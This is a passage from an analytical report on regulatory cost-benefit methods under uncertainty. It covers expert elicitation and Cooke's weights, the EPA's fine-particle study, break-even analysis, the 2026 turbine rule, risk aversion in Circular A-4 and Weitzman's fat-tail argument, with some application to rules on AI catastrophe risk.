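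### Equal weights and Cooke's weights

The simulation requires a single distribution, so analysts usually take a weighted average of the experts' distributions. If one expert gives a 10 per cent chance that a quantity exceeds some value and another gives 30 per cent, the equally weighted average is 20 per cent.

Equal weights are simple and favour nobody. But one expert with extreme views can move the average a long way, regardless of her track record, and the combined distribution can become very wide as more experts join. Cooke's "classical model" bases the weights on a test. Each expert also gives percentiles for 10 to 30 "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores these percentiles for calibration and information.

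Calibration measures how well the expert's percentiles match the true answers. Out of 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as bad as the actual one if the percentiles were right. To calculate it, the analyst takes

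2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, p the expected share of answers in each of the four ranges and s the actual share. She then looks up how often a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds the result.

Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution over all the plausible values. The weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the total for all experts:

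weight = (calibration × information) ÷ Σ (calibration × information)

An expert with a calibration score below a cut-off gets no weight at all.

Suppose three imaginary experts answer 20 seed questions.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 81% |
| Brandt | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 19% |
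| Chen | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.7 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

Two of the four terms are zero for Ahmed, so the formula gives 40 × (0.40 ln(0.40/0.45) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.05)) = 0.89. A chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 about 83 per cent of the time, so he passes easily. Half of the true answers fall outside Chen's ranges, although he was 90 per cent sure of each. His ranges are the narrowest, but that cannot make up for his poor calibration, because calibration scores often differ by a factor of 10,000 and information scores seldom by a factor of more than 3.

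Suppose the experts expect a rule to prevent 100, 200 and 900 deaths a year respectively. With equal weights the average is 400, and at $10 million per statistical life the rule is worth $4 billion. With Cooke's weights the average is about 119, and the rule is worth $1.2 billion. If the rule cost $2 billion, its benefits would exceed its costs only with equal weights.

The method also has to reward honesty, and some obvious scoring systems do not. Suppose a forecaster believes three outcomes have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and her score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. If she reports her real beliefs, her expected score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If she claims to be certain of the first outcome, her expected score rises to 0.50. Under Cooke's scoring, an expert gets the highest expected weight in the long run only by stating what she believes.

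### Whether the weights improve predictions

Cooke and Goossens report that performance weights generally do better than equal weights. The difference was sometimes marginal, often mild and occasionally large. But they developed performance weighting, and the usual comparison favours it because the analyst tests the combined distribution on the same seed questions used to set the weights and to choose the cut-off that gives the best score.

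A fairer test is to hold back some questions, set the weights from the others and see how well the combination predicts the held-back answers. Researchers who have done this have not all reached the same conclusion, partly because of how the test is designed. If they hold back one question at a time, an expert who did badly on that question gets more weight in the combination that predicts it, which biases the test against Cooke's method. If they hold back half the questions, few remain for setting the weights. On this evidence, performance weights probably improve predictions of quantities that resemble the seed questions, though it is hard to say by how much.

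Cooke and Goossens describe a study in which Dutch weather forecasters were much better calibrated up to 12 hours ahead than beyond that. An analyst could test AI specialists on next year's technical results, but good scores would not show that they can judge probabilities over the next thirty years.

The test also cannot check very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 20 events that really have a 1 in 100 chance. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of them happens, compared with 98 per cent if she were right, so 20 questions are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably.

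### The EPA's study of fine particles

Baxter and colleagues give the EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) as their example of elicitation in practice. It deals with deaths caused by fine particles, the subject on which the Academies had urged the EPA in 2002 to consult experts. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the monetary benefits in several of the agency's air pollution analyses, so the results depended heavily on the estimated relationship between particle concentrations and deaths.

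The consulting firm Industrial Economics ran the study with analysts from the EPA and OMB. They had piloted the method on five experts in 2003 and 2004. The pilot protocol, EPA (2003), included a practice round with feedback, but the interviews still felt rushed. For the full study, the team spent 16 months on the protocol, discussed it with more than 30 scientists and tested it on two EPA specialists.

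The team asked the 32 most published authors in the field for nominations, to limit its own influence on the choice of experts. This produced nine experts, mostly epidemiologists. The EPA then added three from a Health Effects Institute list to bring in more expertise in toxicology and medicine. Eight people declined, usually for lack of time.

The interviews took place between January and April 2006 and lasted about eight hours each. The main question was what percentage change in adult deaths from all causes in the United States would follow a permanent fall of 1 microgram per cubic metre in the annual average concentration of fine particles. Before giving numbers, each expert discussed the biological mechanisms, the weaknesses of the main studies, and whether the particles caused the deaths at all. Interviewers also asked the experts for evidence against their own positions. To reduce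 anchoring, the interviewers tried to start with the extremes of the distribution and work inwards, though some experts preferred to begin with the median. Each expert could see the resulting distribution on a screen, along with the number of deaths it implied, and adjust it.

In June the experts met to discuss the results, which the team presented without saying who had given which answer. Four experts then changed some of their judgements, but only one changed his percentiles.

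The experts' median estimates ranged from a 0.7 to a 1.6 per cent fall in deaths. In a country with 2 million adult deaths a year, that would mean 14,000 to 32,000 fewer deaths annually. Ten of the twelve thought it at least 90 per cent likely that the particles caused deaths, while the other two said 70 and 35 per cent. Nearly all the experts gave wider ranges than the most influential studies had reported, so the exercise included uncertainty that the published intervals had left out.

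In the pilot, the medians ranged from zero to 0.7 per cent, and three of the five experts put the probability of a causal link at only 40 to 50 per cent. The EPA's report attributes the change mainly to new research, and possibly in part to the different panel. An agency that relied on the pilot would have estimated less than half the benefit it could claim two years later.

The team used no seed questions because it doubted it could find any that were equally fair to epidemiologists, toxicologists and doctors. An AI panel that included computer scientists, economists and security specialists would have the same problem.

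It did not combine the answers either. Reviewers of the pilot had disagreed about whether to do so, and one warned that the average might be a result none of the experts would accept. The team also noted that it had chosen the panel to cover the range of respected opinion, not as a statistical sample. If ten of the twelve distributions imply that a rule passes, an agency therefore cannot conclude that the rule has an 83 per cent chance of passing, because a different selection of experts could have included more doubters.

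Circular A-4 nevertheless calls for a single distribution of net benefits. One reviewer of the pilot suggested running each expert's distribution through the benefits model separately and combining only the results. An agency that did this could show all twelve estimates to the agency's head alongside the average. In a simplified version of this calculation, removing any one expert changed the pooled result by no more than 8 per cent, which suggests that no individual had much influence. But the experts may have shared errors, because they relied heavily on the same two long-term studies, the American Cancer Society and Six Cities studies. The panel included Arden Pope and Douglas Dockery, leading authors on both.

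### How the EPA used the answers

The agency had already used the pilot results in its uncertainty analyses for the off-road diesel rule and the Clean Air Interstate Rule. It used the full study in its second assessment of the benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act, completed in 2011. According to Baxter and colleagues, the EPA used the twelve distributions in the uncertainty analysis and to help choose its main estimate of how many deaths cleaner air prevents.

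EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) uses the elicitation for a different purpose, as one of several sources on whether fine particles are harmless below some concentration. Only one of the twelve experts included a threshold in his answer, and he was only 50 per cent sure that one existed. The document also lists papers led by Daniel Krewski and Joel Schwartz, who were both among the twelve, so counting the papers and the elicitation as separate opinions would overstate the agreement.

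### What the reviewers said

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarises the comments of six specialists who reviewed the study for the EPA. All six thought it was of high quality. Granger Morgan, who co-wrote one of the standard books on uncertainty, said other parts of the agency would benefit from copying it and urged the team to publish it in a journal. It later appeared as *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*.

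The most serious complaint about the panel was that it had no well-known sceptic. Warner North and Douglas Crawford-Brown both wanted one, and Crawford-Brown noted that a search based on published articles could miss people who publish less. The lack of a sceptic matters because the panel's near agreement on causation is one of the main results. A panel on AI could be skewed in either direction. A search for authors on catastrophic risk would mostly find people who take the risk seriously, and a search for authors on machine learning in general would find many who have never studied the risk.

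Several reviewers also thought the question about causation had confused the experts. Seven experts gave a distribution that assumed a causal link and stated the probability of the link separately. The other five included their doubts about the link in the distribution itself, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. The difference can be large. An expert who expects a 1 per cent fall in deaths if the link is causal, but thinks there is only a 35 per cent chance that it is, has an overall expected fall of 0.35 per cent and a median of zero. The same confusion could arise with AI if some experts gave the probability of catastrophe assuming that very powerful systems are built, and others included their doubts about whether anyone will build them.

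North and Crawford-Brown had general reservations rather than criticisms of this study in particular. Crawford-Brown did not think subjective judgement should be the only basis for describing uncertainty, and North wanted more research before the EPA applied the results widely. The fine-particle experts had decades of health data to interpret, so the objection would be stronger where experts have little evidence besides their own judgement.

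### When to use elicitation

Baxter and colleagues recommend elicitation when the published research is poor, when it deals with circumstances unlike those of the rule, or when nobody has studied the question. How formal it should be depends on the stakes, the available data and the budget. A few telephone calls may be enough for a minor input, but an important one may need full interviews and perhaps a peer review of the process. Their paper expands on HHS's 2016 guidelines but does not have the status of guidelines.

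They also say that experts need some basis for forming and justifying a judgement. An agency would find this condition harder to meet for AI than the conditions about missing research. Specialists can cite arguments and experiments to show that a system might evade its safeguards, but it is much less clear that these support a probability of 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

The EPA task force completed its own white paper in 2011. It too has a chapter on when elicitation is worth doing, which starts with how important the uncertainty is to the decision and what kind of uncertainty it is. The kind matters because the Academies' 1994 warning about averaging applies when experts disagree about the model itself, not just about a number in it.

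The Paperwork Reduction Act is also an obstacle, because it requires an agency to get OMB's approval before collecting the same information from more than nine people. Baxter and colleagues warn that getting approval takes substantial time and effort, and the EPA first planned a panel of nine partly for this reason. A large official survey of AI researchers would need approval too. A panel of nine or fewer would avoid the requirement, but its results would depend more on who was on it.

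In a 2014 article on the use and abuse of expert elicitation, Morgan warned that it should not be used as a cheap substitute for research. An agency should turn to it only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. He also argued that some topics have no experts who know enough to make informed predictions. The procedure itself does not prevent an agency from eliciting estimates on such topics, because people will usually give a percentile when asked.

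A defender of elicitation could reply that the agency has to decide anyway, and that without stated probabilities its staff will rely on their own unstated ones, which nobody can review. This is a good reason to ask experts, but it is not a reason to trust their numbers. Cooke's method is to test the experts on seed questions, whose answers are already known to the analysts, and give little or no weight to those who do badly. This works for reactor accidents and air pollution to the extent that analysts can find suitable seed questions. Nobody has yet shown which seed questions would identify experts whose probabilities of AI catastrophe should be trusted.

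Morgan and Cooke also differ on what to do when experts disagree. In his earlier work, Morgan kept their judgements separate to preserve the range of opinion, and in 2014 he still thought that combining them made sense only in some cases. Cooke and Goossens combine them because a decision-maker needs one distribution to act on. An agency can do both. In 2004, the Science Advisory Board's health committee advised the EPA to present every expert's judgement and examine the reasons for any disagreement, and only then to consider a formal combination.

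## Scenarios and break-even analysis when probabilities are missing

An agency may find no experts whose probabilities it trusts, or the experts may disagree too much for an average to be meaningful. The 2003 Circular A-4 still allows the agency to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is, or to calculate how large a benefit would have to be for the rule to break even.

### Scenarios without probabilities

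OMB allows analysts to leave out probabilities when uncertainty is large enough, for example when there are only a few studies of an environmental effect and their results differ sharply. The analyst can then estimate the rule's effects under several plausible scenarios and add any information that helps readers judge qualitatively which is most likely.

An agency with a billion-dollar rule must attempt a formal uncertainty analysis, and it can do this by running a separate simulation for each scenario. Suppose a rule to keep out a new crop disease costs $1.2 billion a year, and biologists do not know whether the disease can survive the winter. If it can, the simulation gives a mean benefit of $3 billion, with 5th and 95th percentiles of $2 billion and $4.5 billion. If it cannot, the mean benefit is $200 million. The agency reports both distributions and explains why it has not combined them.

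The head of the agency still has to decide. If q is the probability that the disease survives, the rule breaks even when

q × $3 billion + (1 − q) × $0.2 billion = $1.2 billion

which gives q = 0.36. If she ranks options by expected value, she should adopt the rule only if she thinks survival is more than 36 per cent likely. The analysts have avoided stating a probability, but she cannot avoid having some view of it.

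An article for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, calls OMB's guidance on uncertain catastrophes vague and questions whether it was state of the art even in 2003, but acknowledges that decision science has no agreed solution. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes new wording, modelled on the rules for environmental impact statements. Agencies would have to treat even an unlikely catastrophe as foreseeable if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on pure conjecture. An agency that needed to analyse such an outcome would consult OMB about methods and, at a minimum, describe alternative scenarios.

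Under that wording, a dispute about an AI rule would probably begin with whether theoretical arguments and laboratory experiments count as credible scientific evidence of a catastrophe. If the rule's supporters won that argument, the agency would have to describe the catastrophe, but the wording would not specify how much weight to give the description.

### Benefits without a number

OMB also tells agencies to measure benefits they cannot express in money in physical units, such as illnesses avoided, if they can. Otherwise they should describe the benefits, explain why they could not measure them, and say which are the most important. Analysts should also say how good the evidence is. OMB contrasts a known risk to an unknown number of people with a risk whose existence depends on highly speculative assumptions. Critics of an AI rule would put AI catastrophe in the second group.

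In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, the law professors Masur and Posner (2016) distinguish between not knowing what a rule will do and not knowing what its effects are worth. In their example, the Department of Agriculture estimated that a rule on school lunches would cost $3.189 billion but gave no figure for benefits, because it did not know how far better meals would reduce obesity. Children might, for instance, throw away the apples they were served. The rule also illustrates the second problem, because even if children ate the apples and felt better about themselves, self-esteem has no market price. With an AI rule, the difficulty would mostly be predicting its effects, since agencies already have a standard value for preventing a death.

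Missing figures are common. Masur and Posner examined all 106 major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013 and found only two with fully quantified benefits and costs. In 47 of them the agency gave no figure for benefits at all. More recently, 36.7 per cent of 30 major rules that OMB reviewed in the fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*. (The 30 exclude rules that only redistribute federal money.)

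### The break-even calculation

When the missing number is a probability, the analyst can calculate what it would have to be. Setting the expected benefit, which is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss, equal to the cost gives

required reduction in annual probability = annual cost ÷ loss from one event

Break-even analysis suits security rules because an agency can estimate what airport screening costs and what a bomb would destroy, but has little idea how often terrorists will attempt an attack. Analysts often express the result as the number of attacks a rule would have to prevent. For an imaginary screening rule that costs $200 million a year, that number depends heavily on the kind of attack.

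| Loss from one attack | Required reduction in attacks per year | Attacks the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.4 | 2 every 5 years |
| $5 billion | 0.04 | 1 every 25 years |
| $50 billion | 0.004 | 1 every 250 years |

An agency that wants the rule can make the break-even threshold look easy to meet by choosing the largest attack and reporting that preventing one in 250 years would be enough, even though attacks of that size are much rarer. Unless the rule would stop every attack, the attack rate without it must also be higher than the required reduction. If screening would stop only half of the $5 billion attacks, they would have to occur at a rate of 0.08 a year without the rule, or one every 12 or 13 years, for the rule to break even.

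The Department of Justice's rule on prison rape illustrates break-even analysis. The department estimated that better monitoring and security would cost $468.5 million a year. According to Masur and Posner, it did not estimate total benefits because it did not know how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it did put a money value on preventing one. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) reports that value as $310,000 or $480,000 for the forcible rape of an adult prisoner. If only those cases are counted, the rule must prevent about 1,500 a year to break even at the lower value, or 980 at the higher one. A reader can compare these numbers with surveys of how often prisoners report sexual abuse.

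An agency can sometimes justify a rule without the missing probabilities. The Department of Homeland Security set limits on living organisms in the ballast water that ships discharge. It estimated costs of $92 million a year and partial benefits of $141 million to $240 million. It could not estimate most of the benefits because scientists did not know how likely the organisms were to invade or how much damage they would do. The partial benefits already exceeded the costs, so the rule was justified whatever the other benefits were worth, although a fuller estimate might have justified a stricter limit.

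### Whether agencies should state a best guess

The best-known defence of break-even analysis is *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) by Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA during President Obama's first term. OMB recommends the method as one aid to a decision, but Farber reads Sunstein as making it the controlling test in nearly all cases where an agency cannot quantify everything.

Sunstein thinks break-even analysis works best when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits, as Homeland Security did with ballast water. An agency without such a bound could use a related figure, such as the value of a statistical life, then about $9 million, as a ceiling for harms less serious than death. If each prevented rape is valued at that ceiling, the prison rule would have to prevent at least 52 rapes a year to break even. Sunstein also argues more broadly that thinking about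 consequences in this way protects decisions from anecdotes, intuitions and pressure from interest groups.

Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that the bounds will be reliable. Agencies turn to break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to give a single estimate, so he sees no reason to assume that they can identify the highest and lowest plausible values. Agencies have failed to anticipate hijackers using aircraft as weapons, a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown, and a massive blowout at a deep-water oil well. He suggests several causes, including groupthink, optimism, and years of approving similar projects without an accident. The same problems could affect OIRA's reviewers. However, his examples are all dangers that officials underestimated, and people can also overestimate vivid threats such as terrorism.

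He also warns against asking only whether the benefits will probably exceed the break-even value. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and has a 90 per cent chance of producing benefits of $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of producing $2 billion. The benefits will probably be less than the cost, but their expected value is $218 million, so the rule passes. An analyst who dismissed the less likely outcome as implausible would reject the rule.

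Masur and Posner want agencies to go further than break-even analysis and state a best guess, which they call a subjective prior probability. Staff would base it on their experience and whatever evidence they had. The agency would plan how to test the estimate after the rule took effect and revise it as results came in. It would also use the same estimate as other agencies. Masur and Posner suspect that agencies sometimes leave benefits unquantified because a published figure could show that a rule fails a cost-benefit test, or give opponents something to attack in court.

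Masur and Posner reject both sides of an older disagreement about a 1995 EPA rule on waste incinerators. The EPA put money values on cuts in three kinds of pollutant but lacked the data to do so for dioxin, cadmium, mercury and lead. The economist Robert Hahn counted the missing benefits as zero, arguing that any other number would be arbitrary and that zero gave agencies a reason to produce better figures. Richard Parker, a legal scholar, replied that reducing such poisons must have some benefit, and that the EPA should have explained why the incinerators' emissions were a significant risk, even if it had no numbers. Masur and Posner argue that zero is itself a guess, and a worse one than an informed estimate, and that an agency can hardly show that a risk is significant without saying roughly how large it is.

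An incomplete figure can also harm a rule. The EPA estimated that its limits on mercury from power stations would cost $9.6 billion. It valued the benefits of lower mercury only for children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant, at about $5 million. (It also claimed much larger benefits from the fine particles that the same equipment would remove.) In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate. Masur and Posner believe the 1,920 to 1 ratio of costs to mercury benefits influenced the judges. For the mercury benefits alone to cover the cost, reducing mercury's unvalued effects, which included memory loss and heart disease, had to be worth nearly $9.6 billion. A break-even analysis would have shown the judges this threshold, but not whether the benefits were likely to reach it.

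The main weakness of break-even analysis is that it does not show whether a rule is worthwhile. The screening rule breaks even if it prevents one $5 billion attack every 25 years, but someone still has to judge whether it would prevent more or fewer than that. An agency that adopts the rule on economic grounds has in effect judged that it would prevent more. Sunstein therefore disagrees with Masur and Posner less than it seems. Both sides need a judgement about probability, but Sunstein can often accept a rough bound where Masur and Posner want a central estimate. A bound is enough when it puts the whole plausible range well above or well below the break-even value. If the range runs from one attack prevented every 5 years to one every 500, it includes the break-even value, and the agency has to say where in the range the truth probably lies.

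In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein accepts that cost-benefit analysis is difficult, and perhaps impossible, when an agency knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Masur and Posner would ask for a probability anyway, but their plan for correcting it works best for frequent events. For example, the Department of Agriculture can see within a few years whether children eat the apples. But suppose an agency thinks a disaster is equally likely to have an annual probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. After ten years without a disaster, its confidence in the higher figure would fall only from 50 to 48 per cent under Bayes' rule.

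In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomes break-even analysis as long as it does not divert money and attention from measuring benefits. He points out that the federal government has paid for much of the research that made it possible to value important kinds of benefit. This is a good argument for funding research on AI risk, but it does not help an agency that has to decide before the research is finished.

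### The EPA's turbine rule

EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains why the agency stopped putting money values on avoided health effects. The analysis accompanied a rule on new gas turbines' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the release to 12 January.

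Besides false precision, the EPA objected to specific parts of its earlier methods. Analysts often multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by a national average value per ton, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the chemistry of the air and how many people live nearby. The EPA also considers health effects less certain where the air is already fairly clean, and may in future separate benefits in places that meet the national air quality standards from benefits elsewhere. It adds that reductions in fine particles and ozone accounted for most or all of the monetised benefits of many rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. It plans to resume monetising these benefits once it is confident enough in its models, and to seek peer review of any new methods.

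Some of this criticism is fair, particularly the criticism of the national average. But under Circular A-4's provision on scenarios, the EPA could have estimated the benefits twice, first assuming that pollution below the national standards does harm and then assuming that it does not, without assigning a probability to either assumption. Its analysis even mentions alternative assumptions of this kind as a technique the agency is considering.

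The EPA was less cautious with its cost estimates. It did not know how many companies would build a new type of large, efficient turbine, so it assumed two to four every five years. It also assumed a single gas price. It lacked data on the controls that smaller turbines would use, so it substituted the cost of a different system, which it said probably made the estimate too high. It still reported that the rule would save $33.8 million to $87.0 million in present value at a 3 per cent discount rate. The health effects, including early deaths, were also uncertain, but the EPA described them in words instead of giving a dollar value.

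The analysis contains enough figures for a break-even calculation that the EPA did not publish. The rule relaxes the limit for large, efficient turbines that run less than 45 per cent of the time. On the EPA's lower assumption about how many are built, each year's new turbines would save $10.4 million over their lifetimes, because they save more on fuel than they add in construction costs. They would also emit 47 extra tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 920 tons over 30 years when discounted at 3 per cent, the rate used for the money. The relaxed limit therefore does more harm than good if each ton causes more than about $11,300 of damage ($10.4 million ÷ 920).

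The rule also tightens the limits on some other turbines. Equipping those built in a typical year costs about $2.55 million, running the controls costs another $0.62 million a year, and emissions fall by about 114 tons a year. If these controls also last 30 years, they break even at about $6,500 a ton. On these figures, and ignoring side effects such as extra ammonia, tightening these limits is justified only if a ton of emissions does more than $6,500 of damage, and relaxing the other limit is justified only if a ton does less than $11,300. The amounts of pollution are small, but the economic case for each part of the rule depends on the damage per ton, and the EPA declined to give a figure for it.

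Critics said that the EPA could estimate the value of the health benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the analysis considers only the costs to industry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* argues that the agency had long followed accepted practice in valuing cleaner air, and predicts that it will leave out health benefits again when it revises the national standard for fine particles. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the analysis of the 2024 proposal to tighten the turbine standards estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million. According to LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, EPA press secretary Brigit Hirsch said that the agency still considers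 health benefits.

Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, doubts that the change will affect any rule. He told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that in recent years the agency had used dollar values mostly to win public and political support, and seldom to make decisions. Bryan Hubbell, a former EPA official now at Resources for the Future, said that the effect would depend on the kind of rule, and that the change would not directly affect the legality of decisions about national air quality standards. The omission could matter more where the law tells the agency to consider cost, as it does for turbines. If a court compared costs and benefits there, as the Supreme Court did with mercury, it would have a dollar figure only for the costs.

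## Unlikely but very large harms in Circular A-4

A break-even calculation treats a disaster that costs $1 trillion as exactly a thousand times as bad as one that costs $1 billion. A risk-averse person would consider it more than a thousand times as bad. In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to assume, in general, that society is risk neutral. An agency may make a different assumption if it explains why.

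### Risk neutrality

A risk-neutral analyst places the same value on a rule that prevents 100 deaths every year and one that removes a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a million deaths. Both prevent an average of 100 deaths a year, so at $10 million per statistical life, each has an annual benefit of $1 billion.

This approach counts small probabilities in full. If the chance of the million deaths were only 1 in 10 million, removing it would still be worth $1 million a year, and the analyst would have no reason to round that down to zero. She can also add other losses the disaster would cause, such as the collapse of hospitals or trade, provided she estimates them. But she cannot give the deaths or the other losses extra weight for occurring together in one catastrophe.

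OMB's remark that worst-case analyses are "not usually adequate" has the same basis. Executive Order 14303, on scientific standards, also discourages reliance on highly unlikely scenarios. An agency may mention human extinction in its analysis of an AI rule, but extinction affects the expected benefit only if the agency assigns it a probability.

### Certainty equivalents

Economists measure risk aversion with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person values as highly as an uncertain prospect. The usual formula assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that people feel the same about risking a given share of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. The wellbeing they get from consumption c is

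U(c) = c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. (When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of c.) If γ is zero, people are risk neutral. If γ is 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar only a quarter as much as before. The certainty equivalent is then

CE = (average of c^(1 − γ))^(1 ÷ (1 − γ))

Suppose a country's consumption is 1 and it has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing half of it. With γ at 2, the average of 1/c is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 1.001, and the certainty equivalent is 1 ÷ 1.001 = 0.9990. The country would give up 0.10 per cent of its consumption to remove the risk, twice the expected loss of 0.05 per cent. If it stood to lose 90 per cent, the average of 1/c would be 0.999 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.009. Removing the risk would then be worth 0.89 per cent of consumption, compared with an expected loss of 0.09 per cent. For a country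 that consumes $20 trillion a year, these amounts are $178 billion and $18 billion.

| Share of consumption lost | Expected loss from a 0.1% chance | Value of removing the chance, γ = 1.4 | Value of removing the chance, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.38% | 0.89% |
| 99% | 0.10% | 1.3% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% | 3.6% | 50% |

The expected loss barely changes below the second row, but the value of removing the chance of loss keeps rising. The choice between 1.4 and 2 makes little difference for moderate losses but matters more than almost anything else in the calculation when the loss is near-total.

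### What OMB changed in 2023

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) dropped risk neutrality as the starting point and told agencies to take risk aversion into account where practicable and appropriate. Agencies could still assume risk neutrality if a rule had only modest effects on each person, or if people could fully insure themselves against the risk. OMB also warned that firms are often not risk averse, so analysts who assumed otherwise might wrongly predict how firms would respond to a rule.

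A footnote gave the formula for certainty equivalents and, according to Febrizio and colleagues, used 1.4 for the elasticity of marginal utility (γ in the formula above). OMB derived that value from 1,636 estimates in 158 studies. Other ways of selecting the studies gave values of up to 1.8.

OMB presented the change as a return to its own earlier advice. The 1996 guidance from which Circular A-4 developed had recommended certainty equivalents, so the assumption of risk neutrality came later.

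Critics of the draft said that agencies and academics rarely calculate certainty equivalents. OMB replied by citing a paper on flood defences and a 2022 Department of Agriculture proposal on poultry farmers' contracts. Both show that the calculation is possible, but the losses they involve are far smaller than those from an AI catastrophe.

Business groups called the presumption of risk aversion arbitrary and linked it to the precautionary principle. OMB answered that following the principle leads to more caution than would maximise welfare, whereas a certainty equivalent measures how much caution people want. Representatives of oil and chemical companies, among others, suggested that risk-seeking behaviour might be as common as risk aversion. OMB rejected this suggestion, saying that most of the evidence was against it.

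Susan Dudley objected that regulations affect large populations, so the average result over many trials is what matters. OMB accepted this for rules with small effects on each person but not for rules that prevent large, concentrated losses. Her argument works for car crashes, because a country has thousands a year and the total is fairly predictable, but not for a catastrophe that harms everyone at once, because there would be no other trials to average it against.

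The peer reviewers tended to agree with OMB. OMB lists the economist Kip Viscusi and the law professor Cary Coglianese among those who praised the removal of risk neutrality. Viscusi thought risk neutrality suitable when losses are spread widely but not when individuals lose a great deal. However, in *Prologue to W. Kip Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments*, he explains that he mostly proposed changes to the 2003 text that differed from OMB's.

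Some reviewers had doubts about the section. OMB cites Kenneth Gillingham as a supporter but also cites him alongside the complaint that certainty equivalents are impractical, and it cites William Pizer alongside Dudley's objection. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, the reviewers met online on 10 July 2023, but not to reach a consensus, and OMB asked them for independent comments.

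When OMB reinstated the 2003 text in 2025, agencies lost the formula, the recommended coefficient and the presumption in favour of using them. An agency can still use a certainty equivalent, but it must now make its own case for departing from risk neutrality. It could cite OMB's evidence for a coefficient of 1.4, which does not depend on the withdrawn version being in force.

Losing the formula may matter less for deaths than for economic losses. OMB meant it for values that did not already reflect people's attitudes to risk. The value of a statistical life already reflects them, because it is based on what people pay for safety. So even under the 2023 text, an agency would probably have had reason to apply the formula only to survivors' economic losses in an AI catastrophe, not to the deaths.

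### Weitzman's theorem

The table shows that a risk-averse society would give up a great deal to avoid a near-total loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that under some conditions it should give up almost everything. His argument depends on fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

Heights have thin tails, since no one is twice as tall as the average man, but changes in share prices have fat tails. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) reports that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3 per cent, whereas a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a maximum of about 16 per cent.

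Weitzman applied this to climate change. Scientists put a 90 per cent probability on warming of 2 to 5 degrees if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, which leaves about 5 per cent for more than 5 degrees. The evidence does not show whether the probabilities follow a bell curve or have a fat tail. With a bell curve, there is little chance of more than 6 degrees, but with a fat tail, the chance of more than 10 degrees is above 1 per cent.

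A simplified example shows how this can break the calculation. Let a country have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth of its present consumption, a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth, and so on. With γ at 2, each outcome adds its probability multiplied by 1/c to the average:

0.001 × 10 = 0.01
0.0001 × 100 = 0.01
0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01

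Each further step adds 0.01, so the total has no limit and the certainty equivalent is zero. This means the country should be willing to give up almost all its consumption to remove the risk. If each step were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the terms would be 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, and the total would level off just above 0.011.

The answer depends as much on risk aversion as on the tail. With γ at 1.4, the same fat tail gives a finite answer, and removing the risk is worth about 0.56 per cent of consumption. Weitzman used a still fatter tail, for which the total is infinite even at 1.4. He expected such tails because an analyst with little data does not know how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for that uncertainty gives her distribution a fatter tail than that of the process she is studying. This would apply strongly to AI, where there are no past catastrophes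 to learn from.

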